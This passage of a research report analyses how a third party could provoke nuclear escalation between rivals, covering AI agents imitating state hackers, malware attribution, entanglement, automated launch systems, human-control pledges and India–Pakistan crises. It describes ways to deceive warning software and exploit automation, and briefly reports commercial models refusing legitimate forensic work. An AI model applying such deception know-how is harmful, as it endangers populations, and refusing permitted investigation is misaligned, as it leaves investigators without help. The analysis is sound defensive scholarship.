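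The best recent evidence that a deceiver could get the wrong state blamed comes from *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed AI agents to behave like five well-known hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, then ran them against AI defenders on simulated networks. The agents broke into the simulated company network in all ten attempts. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used there appeared in the published profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that an individual can now pass for a state's hackers, which undermines attribution based on behaviour.

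The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the agents had received the published profiles as instructions and the researchers then scored them against the same profiles. Nobody asked an investigator to say who had carried out the attacks. Intelligence agencies also know things about these groups that no public profile contains. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents made the same unexpected move, which appeared in none of the profiles, and an investigator might learn to recognise it as a sign of imitation. On the simulated military network, the defenders stopped or stalemated the agents in all ten attempts. Most of the researchers, including all four lead authors, are affiliated with a company that develops this kind of AI, so they have some interest in it looking powerful.

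Investigators have made progress too. Older programs for attributing malware had to choose a culprit from a list of known groups, even when the real one wasn't on it. In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) present a system that can leave a sample unattributed. In their hardest test, 87% of the malware samples came from 60 groups that were new to the system, and it left 94% of those samples unattributed. For malware from groups already on its list, they report a precision of 92%.

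These figures are good, but they would not be safe to rely on in a crisis. Out of 1,000 samples in that test, 870 would come from unknown groups, and the system would wrongly name a culprit for about 52 of them. Even if it correctly named the culprit for all 130 samples from known groups, 52 of its 182 accusations, more than a quarter, would be wrong. A catalytic attacker may well be an actor who is not on any list of known groups. The test also used malware from groups unfamiliar to the system, which is an easier problem than malware designed to look like a familiar group's.

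Language models speed up the investigation of cyberattacks but can also mislead investigators. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Some commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a freely available model on its own computers. The analysis reconstructed what the intruder had done but did not identify OpenAI. *LCC-LLM* (2026) warns that general-purpose models can invent threats and make claims about malware that the code doesn't support. A confident but false answer would do the most harm in the first hours after an attack, when officials have little to compare it with.

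Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents directly. An investigator places distinctive text where the agent will read it, then asks the AI supplier to search its records for that text. In their tests, this identified the right account almost every time when the owner wasn't trying to hide, and a subtler version still worked when the owner was. But the method works only if the agent is still active and the supplier cooperates. It also doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers, as a state planning a false flag probably would. The method would be most useful for quickly explaining an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

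Generous and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually make confident attribution impossible, for example by flooding the world with disinformation about who was responsible. They do not test this claim. They note that satellites and analysis of nuclear material make it very hard to carry out a nuclear attack anonymously, so they are mainly concerned about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

On this evidence, AI probably helps attackers hide more than it helps them frame a particular state. If anybody can imitate Russian or North Korean hackers, a careful government should treat a resemblance to them as weak evidence, so forging one achieves less. AI also speeds up investigations, which matters more the longer leaders are willing to wait. But leaders who stop trusting technical evidence may go by motive instead and blame the rival they already suspect.

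## From a misread attack to a nuclear decision

A government that wrongly blames its rival for an attack can still protest, wait for better evidence or retaliate with conventional weapons. Researchers describe four factors that could push it towards nuclear use: fear of losing its nuclear weapons, damage to systems that its nuclear and conventional forces share, responses by officers or machines without a new decision by its leaders, and public demands for retaliation.

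### How many minutes leaders have

Decision times are shortest when the warning is of incoming missiles. Johnson gives a figure of under three minutes for NORAD's initial assessment, and Gates gives three to seven minutes for a president's decision. The two figures are compatible because they cover different stages. Both describe the United States, and other nuclear states may be faster or slower.

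Leaders must decide within minutes only when sensors indicate that missiles are in flight. If they blame a rival for a hacked radar station or a threatening video, they could in principle take days to respond. A third party that wants a decision within minutes must either fake a missile attack, which is very hard, or make the victim fear that a real one is coming.

### Fear of losing the weapons

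If B blames C for a failed radar and expects a missile strike next, it may want to fire its own missiles while it still can. Strategists call this "use or lose" pressure.

B may misread the attack and still decide not to fire. If it fires, it starts a nuclear war, whereas if it waits, C may never attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B expects 100 million deaths if C strikes first, but 80 million if B strikes first and destroys some of C's weapons. Striking first then leads to fewer expected deaths only if B is more than 80% sure that C is about to attack. If B thought its own strike would reduce the deaths to 30 million, it would only need to be more than 30% sure. A false attack is therefore most dangerous when the victim believes that striking first would prevent most of the damage.

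Small nuclear states may reason differently. Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, argues that a country such as North Korea or Israel may be too small to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so its first move in a crisis might also be its only one. But North Korea could not escape American retaliation by firing first, so its leaders would probably do so only if they believed they were about to be destroyed anyway.

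Cyber operations can create the same fear. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that this could happen regardless of how well such operations would work. He describes three ways a state might wrongly conclude that someone is attacking its nuclear deterrent. It could mistake espionage for an attack, malware could spread by accident from conventional systems to nuclear ones, or the state could blame a rival for a third party's operation.

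The first and third of these mistakes could occur together. Lindsay notes that states have reason to enter a rival's nuclear command network to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable its weapons in wartime. A victim that finds an intruder may not know the intruder's purpose. A third party that only wanted to steal secrets could therefore lead B to fear that C was preparing to disarm it.

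Chinese scholars as well as American strategists have written about this fear. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) summarises a 2018 study in which Chen and Zhu of Tsinghua University argued that AI could weaken the credibility of nuclear retaliation without making retaliation impossible, and that states might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. They also suggested ways to reduce the pressure, such as silos that can better withstand a first strike. The concern is still an inference, because no state has ever fired a nuclear weapon for fear of losing it.

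### When nuclear and conventional forces share systems

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) examined another route to nuclear war. "Entanglement" means that nuclear forces depend on equipment that conventional weapons can threaten, such as satellites, radars and communication links that also serve conventional forces. An enemy might attack this equipment to win a conventional battle and, in doing so, also damage the nuclear command system. Acton calls this an "incidental attack".

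*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives the example of boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide towards their target at very high speed. If the United States deployed conventional versions, Russia's early-warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. The United States would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war, even though Russia also needs them to detect nuclear missiles. Russian officers might be unable to tell whether the attack was meant to protect conventional weapons or to hide a nuclear strike.

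*Escalation through Entanglement* calls this kind of mistake "misinterpreted warning". It also describes a "damage-limitation window", the period in which a state still expects that it can reduce the harm a nuclear war would do to it. An attack on its command systems might make the state think this period is ending and it has to act soon.

Acton thinks the risk is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons can reach command systems more easily, more of those systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and the United States has reduced its back-up systems since the Cold War to save money. China, Russia and the United States are also developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on command systems. Acton expects similar risks between any two nuclear-armed states, though he has not studied the other pairs in detail.

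China's posture could make an incidental attack more dangerous. Acton wrote in 2019 that China seemed to be considering launch under attack, a posture much like launch on warning. He thought China was more likely to adopt this posture temporarily in a crisis than to maintain it every day. Damage to its early-warning system would then be especially frightening, because China would be relying on that system to launch in time.

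Acton's work is about two rivals, but a third party could exploit the same weakness. It might attack a satellite to disrupt conventional communications, or even to demand a ransom, without knowing that nuclear forces also used the satellite. The victim would have good reason to suspect its rival, because it would already expect its rival to make such an attack. According to NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, limited or reversible attacks on command systems are attractive early in a crisis because they bring a military advantage and outsiders are unlikely to notice them.

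Entanglement also provides a less alarming explanation for the damage. Acton argues that officials who know an attack might have a conventional purpose are less likely to overreact. Even if B wrongly blamed C for damaging its satellite, this knowledge could help B conclude correctly that no nuclear strike was coming.

Some officials may find this explanation hard to accept. In Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, the Russian analysts Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write that politicians and military experts underestimate the danger because they firmly believe escalation would be deliberate. Someone with this belief might assume C damaged the satellite as the first step in a planned nuclear attack.

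The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of government policy, threatened possible nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks rivals might dismiss it as bluster. The threat may deter a rival, but a third party that wanted a nuclear war could use it to choose what to attack. The shared systems and the military plans exist, but the step from an attack on those systems to nuclear use is still an inference.

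### Delegated and automated responses

A state can give officers authority to retaliate if an attack kills its leaders or cuts them off. This makes a surprise attack on the leaders less useful. But an attack on communications might transfer the decision to officers who know less about the crisis and can't ask anyone whether the war is real.

Public information about these arrangements is limited. According to India's 2003 statement on its nuclear command, which Saalman describes, a cabinet committee approves alternative chains of command for retaliatory strikes. Such a chain doesn't necessarily allow officers to fire without a political leader's orders. In China, according to a 2024 report that Saalman also cites, nuclear orders would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. This saves time but leaves fewer officers who might question an order based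 on a false report.

Automation could remove the human decision. A third party would then only need to deceive the automated system, and the five links would shrink to three, because a successful attempt and execution could lead straight to nuclear use. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a precedent for automating launch decisions in the Soviet "dead hand", which was meant to ensure retaliation even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. They think automation might also appeal to weaker states losing ground to their rivals.

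Such a system would be much easier for a third party to trigger if it launched on a single radar report than if it waited for evidence of nuclear explosions and also checked whether the leaders were alive. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes automated Russian nuclear use as a worrying possibility, not as something known to exist.

Automation is more likely to affect steps before a nuclear launch decision, such as raising alert levels, moving launchers or directing air defences. Even if people still controlled every nuclear weapon, an automated conventional response could attack the wrongly accused state and give it a reason to retaliate. Strict procedures can have a similar effect without automation, as when the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off needlessly in June 1980.

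### Public pressure to retaliate

Hersman warns that disinformation can create enough public pressure to make a leader act early, even if the leader knows that some of the details are false or incomplete. This would weaken one of the safeguards in the five-link process, because the deception could work without convincing the leader if it convinced enough voters and made restraint look weak.

Corrections may arrive too late to reduce that pressure. In one of Hersman's examples from 2018, a self-described cardiologist claimed that a photograph of two children after a gas attack in Syria was fake. His post received 12,569 retweets in less than a week. He admitted his mistake two days after posting, but the correction received 43 retweets. This is good evidence that a false story can spread much further than its correction, but it doesn't show that leaders retaliate because of such stories.

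Survey evidence gives some reason to expect restraint. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) found that the public was less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,025 Americans were less supportive of retaliation when they were less certain who was responsible, though the strength of this effect depended on whom they suspected and on their own political party. A catalytic attacker would frame an existing rival, so people might accept weaker evidence than they would against a friendly country.

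Public pressure can build only if the public knows about the attack and has time to react. It could matter during a crisis that lasts for days, but hardly during the few minutes after a missile warning. A secret intrusion into a nuclear network might never become public.

Disinformation can also make a state slower to respond. Researchers at King's College London found that the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik spread 138 contradictory accounts of the 2018 attempt to assassinate Sergei Skripal in Britain in the four weeks after it happened. Britain still persuaded many allies to expel Russian diplomats, but several European Union states were reluctant. Conflicting stories, like the mixed clues in the Olympics malware, could leave a government too unsure to attack anyone.

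### Can a crisis jump to the nuclear level?

Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Hersman thinks a modern crisis might skip most of the rungs, and compares this to a wormhole, a theoretical shortcut between distant points in space. She argues that disinformation or another hostile act short of open fighting could suddenly produce a strategic crisis.

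Her argument reverses part of an older theory, the "stability-instability paradox". In 1965, Glenn Snyder suggested that two states might feel freer to fight small conflicts if both were sure that neither would risk nuclear war. Hersman suspects that competition through disinformation and cyberattacks could make a strategic crisis more likely, even as it makes conventional war between nuclear states less likely. Such operations can threaten a government's authority at home, and rivals have no shared understanding of how serious the operations are.

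Hersman's account of this jump is more convincing for some steps than for others. A fake could persuade leaders to act hastily, and public anger could narrow their options. If the rivals then attacked each other's shared warning systems, each might fear a nuclear strike. But most of her real examples of disinformation, including the Skripal case, ended in diplomatic damage or confusion, and none shows an information operation leading directly to nuclear use. Hersman also uses "strategic" more broadly than "nuclear", to include disinformation that could paralyse a government.

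Other researchers emphasise a firebreak, a barrier that stops one kind of conflict from turning into another. Johnson cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1965 that people had drawn a strong distinction between nuclear and other weapons since the nuclear era began, and that this distinction was tending to grow stronger. Johnson adds that recent research has questioned how firmly the public opposes nuclear use.

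The survey by Kreps and Schneider suggests a similar barrier between cyberattacks and physical retaliation. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) cite it as evidence in a debate between "effects-based" and "means-based" views of escalation. The effects-based view is that the amount of damage determines the response, while the means-based view is that the response also depends on whether the attacker used malware or a bomb, even if the damage is the same. The survey supports the means-based view, at least among members of the public who are not under attack.

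This barrier also makes some nuclear threats harder to believe. Kreps and Schneider argue elsewhere that if the United States intends to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, it needs a way to make that threat credible despite the public's hesitation. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame with 580 players to explore whether leaders would hesitate too.

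Hersman's view and the firebreak view conflict less than they seem to. Hersman mostly describes technical barriers, such as separate satellites for nuclear and conventional forces, and writes that these have "all but disappeared". Kreps and Schneider describe people's reluctance to respond to one kind of attack with another. That reluctance can remain even as the equipment becomes more entangled.

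Whether a catalytic attack leads to war depends largely on what the victim thinks has happened. If B knows that someone has hacked its radar, reluctance to answer a cyberattack with bombs could stop the escalation. But if the hacker makes the radar show incoming nuclear missiles, B thinks C has already launched a nuclear attack. This firebreak therefore protects well against an obvious cyberattack but very little against a successful fake missile attack, though the fake is much harder to produce.

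### What is publicly known about AI in nuclear forces

By 2026, governments had published much more about human control than about the software in their nuclear systems. Saalman's survey of China, India and the United States found more official information in the United States than in either of the others. For China and India, she relied heavily on technical, media and industry reports, which often identify a system that could use AI without showing that it does.

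| State | Official position | Outside reports or historical evidence | Inference or possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strategic Command plans to use AI to speed up human decisions | AI work on maintaining and managing the nuclear stockpile | AI may help diagnose faults in nuclear communications equipment |
| China | It wants better early warning, command and control, and rapid response | An air force academy has worked on AI that predicts the path of hypersonic missiles | AI could help sort warning data and support decisions on nuclear-capable bombers |
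| Russia | People have the decisive role in nuclear matters | The Soviet "dead hand" is a precedent for automation | Russia might automate launch decisions in future |

The American commander, General Anthony Cotton, testified in March 2025 that there were opportunities to move towards adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture". This suggests that the military wanted to use more AI, but not that AI was already deciding whether a warning was real. He also said that AI would remain under human authority.

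The Chinese academy's reported work on hypersonic missiles is relevant to early warning, but it doesn't show that China has put the software into service or that the software would advise anyone on nuclear retaliation.

### Pledges of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, note that this echoed a 2022 joint document by Britain, France and the United States. The 2022 pledge was broader because it also covered actions "critical to informing" the decision.

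The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that Russia, India and Pakistan have also made statements in favour of human control. A human is "in the loop" if the system needs a person's approval before it attacks a particular target. As of July 2026, however, the nuclear powers had not agreed on how AI could be used in nuclear operations, and the major ones were not discussing how to implement or enforce human control. The UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command and control in 2025, but its resolutions on such matters don't bind states.

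Some commitments are also vaguer than others. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" without specifying nuclear weapons. Saalman sees this as a return to China's older, broader wording. She was also unsure whether the Trump administration would keep the 2022 American policy, but the administration reaffirmed it in a May 2026 report.

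New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", because leaders were unlikely to give a machine control of nuclear weapons anyway. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and if they are right, the pledge is most valuable for the states least likely to keep it.

If states honour a pledge to keep people in control of nuclear launches, a third party could not start a nuclear war by deceiving a launch computer alone, but it could still deceive the people who control the weapons. Suppose an intruder corrupts the software that combines B's radar and satellite data, so that it reports an attack by C. An analyst passes on the report, officers brief the president, the president orders retaliation, and a crew launches the missiles. B has kept its pledge because people approved every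 step. AI Frontiers argues that nuclear use will always come down to decisions by political leaders, but a catalytic attacker would be trying to influence those decisions.

The broader 2022 wording doesn't fully solve this problem. It requires people to be involved in the actions that inform the decision, but they may not be able to check the machine's conclusion. Unless officers can still see separate sensor reports, as they could in 1979 and 1980, an extra person may only approve the same mistake.

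Pledges about nuclear weapons also do not cover conventional attacks on systems that nuclear forces use. The United States calls for human control over nuclear decisions, but for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous conventional weapons. Such a weapon could destroy a radar that also serves nuclear forces, and the attack would not break any pledge about nuclear launches. The victim might then face the entanglement problem Acton describes.

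The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". A change in launch posture would help a deceived leader more than that principle does. Acton writes that incidental attacks would be less risky if Russia or the United States relied less on plans to launch under attack, or abandoned them. A president who didn't have to launch before missiles landed could wait to find out whether the attack was real.

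## China, India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and both claim Kashmir. After militants attacked in Indian-controlled Kashmir in 2019 and 2025, India blamed Pakistan and struck targets inside the country. According to the political scientist Christopher Clary in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), these are the only two times one nuclear-armed state has used airpower on another's territory. If the militants acted on their own, both crises were cases of catalytic escalation, which makes this region the best place to compare the theory with real events.

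Malinda Meegoda's chapter in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov, 2020), the South Asia volume of a SIPRI series, also compares the region with the Cold War rivals. Its leaders have less time to respond to an attack and more possible culprits to consider. Ballistic missiles there reach their targets in less than ten minutes, whereas the distance between the United States and the Soviet Union gave their leaders longer to respond. Neither superpower suffered a terrorist attack on its own soil that it blamed on the other.

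China further complicates the rivalry between India and Pakistan because it has a disputed border with India and supplies weapons to Pakistan. Indian writers tend to see China as their country's main nuclear threat, while Pakistan's nuclear doctrine focuses on India. A weapon that India builds with China in mind can therefore frighten Pakistan.

The short flight times have mattered less in practice than they might seem to. India struck 12 days after the attack in 2019 and 15 days after the one in 2025. Pakistan also stores its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, according to Saima Aman Sial, a Pakistani contributor to the SIPRI volume, so it probably couldn't launch on warning. This safeguard is weaker in a crisis, because Pakistan plans to ready its weapons quickly if one occurs. Sial adds that the nuclear weapons Pakistan is developing for use at sea will need their warheads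 and missiles kept together.

### Three possible third parties

An armed group has the clearest motive to provoke a clash between India and Pakistan. Clary writes that the killing of tourists in 2025 called into question the Indian government's efforts to restore normal life in Kashmir. A military clash would do that on a larger scale and bring the dispute back to the world's attention. Neither aim requires a nuclear war, and a group with bases in Pakistan would have a lot to lose in one. The group doesn't need AI either, because Pakistan has such a long record of supporting militants that a group can get it blamed without planting false evidence.

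Such a group is a third party only if Pakistan did not order the attack. Pakistan may also have helped or tolerated some groups without sending them on a particular mission. India could hold Pakistan responsible for their attacks too, without being deceived about who ordered them.

Meegoda imagines a more technical attack, in which a non-state group uses a cyberweapon like Stuxnet to disrupt a civilian or military facility and the victim blames the rival state. Meegoda thinks a group could "realistically" acquire such a weapon. But Stuxnet took years to prepare, and no armed group in the region is known to have done anything similar.

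China might gain if a war weakened India, and it would also learn how well its weapons work. In 2025 Pakistan had modern Chinese fighters, air-to-air missiles and air defences, and Clary notes that their performance mattered to possible buyers and to states that fear a war with China. China also has the intelligence services and technical skill for deceptions that would be beyond most armed groups. But the Cold War objection to catalytic war applies fully to China. It borders both countries, so a nuclear war between them would be a disaster on its borders, and India could retaliate against it if the plot were discovered.

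The clearest evidence of a Chinese role in 2025 is the weapons it supplied to Pakistan. They made Pakistan better able to fight, but this is ordinary support for a partner and does not suggest that China wanted the conflict to start. A Chinese plot to set India and Pakistan against each other belongs to the imagined grade. In a crisis between India and China, the third party could be Pakistan or an armed group. Clashes on the India-China border killed more than twenty soldiers in 2020, though neither side used firearms.

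Outside hackers and propagandists might want money, attention or a victory for the side they support. They can show a forged video to millions of people far more easily than they can break into a military network. Fabricated media from 2025 is well documented, but there is little evidence of who made it. Many of the forgers were probably Indians or Pakistanis supporting their own country rather than outsiders, and they may not have wanted a war.

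### What scholars in the region expect from AI

The SIPRI volume grew out of a workshop in Colombo on 25 and 26 February 2019. Indian aircraft bombed Pakistan on the workshop's second day. Even so, the contributors did not endorse the view that AI could cause a nuclear war between India and either Pakistan or China in the foreseeable future. India and Pakistan had few military uses for AI at the time, and Roy, one of the two Indian contributors, expected India's cautious procurement system to keep progress slow.

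Topychkanov, the editor, analysed a crisis in five stages, from rivalry and limited strikes to conventional war and nuclear use. He found that AI had a supporting role in most of them, mainly in surveillance and drones. He saw two risks as more immediate. The first is that new warning systems might be unreliable, and the countries are so close that they would have no time to check an alarm. The second is that a drone that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear weapon might make a rival fear a surprise nuclear attack.

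Sial worries mainly that AI could help India find Pakistan's mobile missiles and destroy them with precise conventional weapons. Pakistan might then keep its nuclear forces ready to fire. Like Geist and Lohn, she points out that states may respond to what they imagine a rival's AI can do. The Indian analyst Sethi (2026) lists four ways AI could make deterrence less stable, and she also starts with fears that retaliatory forces might not survive.

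The SIPRI volume has no Chinese contributor, but Saalman summarises work by the Tsinghua scholars Chen and Zhu, who have a similar worry about the credibility of nuclear retaliation. Scholars in all three countries therefore worry mainly about how AI affects relations between the rivals. A third party might benefit from the resulting fear, but third parties aren't central to any of these arguments.

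The SIPRI volume does discuss deception, with Roy mentioning poisoned data and Sial mentioning deepfakes. But Topychkanov writes that nobody had answered the question of who would want to provoke a nuclear war by such means, and some workshop participants doubted that terrorists would use AI this way. A year later, Johnson also left open the question of who would attempt it.

*AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), says AI is not yet running nuclear launch systems in the region. It predicts that the danger will come from AI in conventional forces, which could speed up fighting, shorten the time for decisions and make attacks easier to deny. Deniability is the most relevant of these to catalytic escalation. If India and Pakistan both got used to denying their own drone attacks, each would struggle to convince the other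 that a third party had launched one.

### The 2019 bombing and air strikes

On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Muhammad, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. After an attack in 2016, India had sent troops on raids across the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. In 2019 it went further and launched an air strike. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* notes that the strike was on undisputed Pakistani territory.

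Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. It returned him on 1 March, and the crisis eased. According to the SIPRI volume, both sides had used aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, though neither responded as if a nuclear attack were under way.

Sial writes that the crisis showed how manipulated information can lead to escalation, but she gives no example of a fake that changed a decision. Johnson also uses the 2019 crisis in his Modern War Institute article, where he imagines a similar danger. In his scenario, a non-state group spreads propaganda on social media after a terrorist attack with many victims and starts a spiral of escalation between two countries such as India and Pakistan. In 2019 the bombing alone was enough to cause air strikes. A group also claimed responsibility, which made it fairly clear who had carried out the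 attack, so the dispute was about Pakistan's part in it.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, damaging some property but killing nobody. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, the missile's guidance system apparently contained target coordinates, and India had no way to destroy the missile after launch.

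Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, reports that Pakistan did not fire back. Gluck (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan*, noted that Pakistan condemned the launch but did not appear to threaten retaliation in public. A Stimson Center article reports that Pakistan's military spokesman, at a press conference, called the missile "certainly unarmed". He did not accuse India of firing it deliberately, and left India to explain.

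Pakistan's reasons for holding back are partly inferred. The missile had landed and done little harm before Pakistan's leaders had anything to decide. It was the only one, and it came in peacetime. Pakistan also stores its warheads separately, which made a hasty nuclear response unlikely. CISS, a Pakistani research centre, credits the country with "extreme restraint" and contrasts its behaviour with launch under attack. A state with that posture would have had to judge the missile while it was still in the air.

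The restraint came despite poor communication. India and Pakistan already had a military hotline and an agreement to notify each other of missile tests, but Pakistani officials complained that India stayed silent for more than 24 hours after the launch. India made its first public statement on 11 March. In an interview with South Asian Voices, the analyst Frank O'Donnell proposed extending the notification agreement to cruise missiles and adding a procedure for reporting accidental launches immediately. Such a procedure would also help if a hacker caused a launch, provided the country that owned the missile noticed.

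No third party was involved in the accident, but it is the closest real case to the hijacked drone that Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green imagined. Pakistan knew the missile was India's and had to judge whether India's government had ordered the launch. It allowed that the launch might have been a mistake even before India explained it. This is encouraging, but intent would be much harder to judge after a drone strike on a radar station in the middle of a war.

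India first blamed a technical malfunction, but in August 2022 the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures (Kadidal, 2022). The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* describes a 2024 court filing in which the air force said that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached and that the operations team had ignored warnings.

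These findings have not persuaded everyone in Pakistan. Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst, rules out an accident and thinks India most likely fired the missile deliberately. An admission, an inquiry and three dismissals did not remove suspicion even in peacetime, so a government whose drone was hijacked during a war would struggle to prove that it had not been in control.

### Four days of fighting in May 2025

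On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. McClafferty (2026) reports in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* that India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack, while Pakistan denied it and called the attack an Indian false flag. Clary found that India had released little information tying Pakistan to the Resistance Front, the group he says was responsible. Most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion anyway, because of Pakistan's record.

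This was catalytic escalation if the group acted alone. If Pakistan ordered the attack, or if India staged it, as Pakistan claims, then one of the two rivals started the crisis and the escalation was not catalytic. The public evidence does not settle who was responsible.

India struck nine sites on 7 May, avoiding Pakistani military targets. It said it had attacked only "terrorist infrastructure", but Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians. Pakistan then shot down several Indian aircraft, perhaps as many as four. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, Pakistan sent drones against Indian bases in 15 places that night. India attacked Pakistani radars with drones the next day, and Pakistan launched drones and missiles at 36 locations.

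India and Pakistan had never before both used drones against each other. Apart from an accidental launch in 2022, India had never fired a cruise missile at Pakistan, and Pakistan had never fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it their worst direct fighting since the Kargil War of 1999, while McClafferty calls it the worst since the war of 1971. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

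Possibly the most dangerous strike hit Nur Khan, an air base near Pakistan's capital, on 10 May. The base is just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Clary told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said it "left us with no option but to retaliate", and Pakistan did so with conventional weapons. Acton warns about this kind of mistake in his work on entanglement, and here it occurred without a third party or forged information.

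The fighting ended that evening, when the heads of military operations agreed to a ceasefire over their hotline after diplomacy by the United States and others. Clary found that both governments tried to control the escalation, though each side's choices sometimes surprised the other. They also made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises.

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries. She concludes that both sides saw little incentive to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control a conventional conflict, which made them more willing to fight one. The interviews took place after a crisis that had ended without disaster, so they may overstate how well founded the participants' confidence was. If McClafferty is right, an armed group would have a reasonable chance of provoking a conventional clash, but would have to overcome strong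 reluctance on both sides to provoke a nuclear war.

### Fabricated media in 2025

The 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan closely resembled Johnson's propaganda scenario. A terrorist attack raised tensions, and fabricated stories spread while the two countries were fighting. Clary describes the amount of false information as exceptional.

Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) reports that on 8 May a deepfake video appeared to show President Trump saying he would "destroy Pakistan". India and Pakistan depended heavily on American diplomacy to end the fighting, so a believable fake of this kind could have damaged trust in the main mediator. Any damage was evidently brief, since both countries accepted American help two days later. Bellingcat also reports that a deepfake reached the mainstream media.

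Other false stories did not depend on AI. Clary cites reports that Indian television channels broadcast invented news that Islamabad had fallen and Karachi had been attacked. He also thinks the Pakistani government made up claims, including one that Indian missiles aimed at Pakistan had fallen near the Indian city of Amritsar. A third party spreading false stories would have had to compete for attention with journalists and officials on both sides.

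The best evidence that a fabrication fooled a senior official comes from 15 May, when Dar, who was also deputy prime minister, cited a fake *Daily Telegraph* article in Pakistan's Senate. The article, on a fabricated front page of the British newspaper, called Pakistan's air force "The Undisputed King of the Skies". Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* confirmed that the newspaper had never published it. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* found signs of AI generation on the page, including jumbled text and a misspelt web address.

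Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, reports that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn had also exposed the fake. India's Press Information Bureau accused Pakistan of "intentionally" giving it official weight, but Dar may have believed it. He used it to praise his own side five days after the ceasefire. The case shows that a poor forgery can get past a foreign minister and his staff when they want to believe it. It is much weaker evidence that a forged threat could persuade them to order an attack.

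None of these fabrications is known to have caused a military strike. AI probably made some of them easier to make or more convincing, but the Pahalgam killings and the exchange of strikes are enough to explain the escalation. The use of drones isn't evidence that AI contributed to the escalation either, because people can fly drones by remote control.

### How far each episode went

The table compares the three episodes, with the fabricated media of 2025 in a separate column from the attack that started the crisis. Only the two militant attacks led to a military response.

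| Link | Pulwama bombing, 2019 | Indian missile, 2022 | Pahalgam attack, 2025 | Fabricated media, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Observed, but Pakistan's role disputed and any wish for war unproven | None, since it was an accident | Observed, but responsibility disputed | Fakes observed, motives mostly unknown |
| Execution | Observed | Accidental launch observed | Observed | Observed |
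| Belief | India held Pakistan responsible | Pakistan did not accuse India of intent | India held Pakistan responsible | A minister repeated one fake |
| Military response | Air strikes by both sides | None | Four days of strikes | None known |
| Nuclear use | None | None | None | None |

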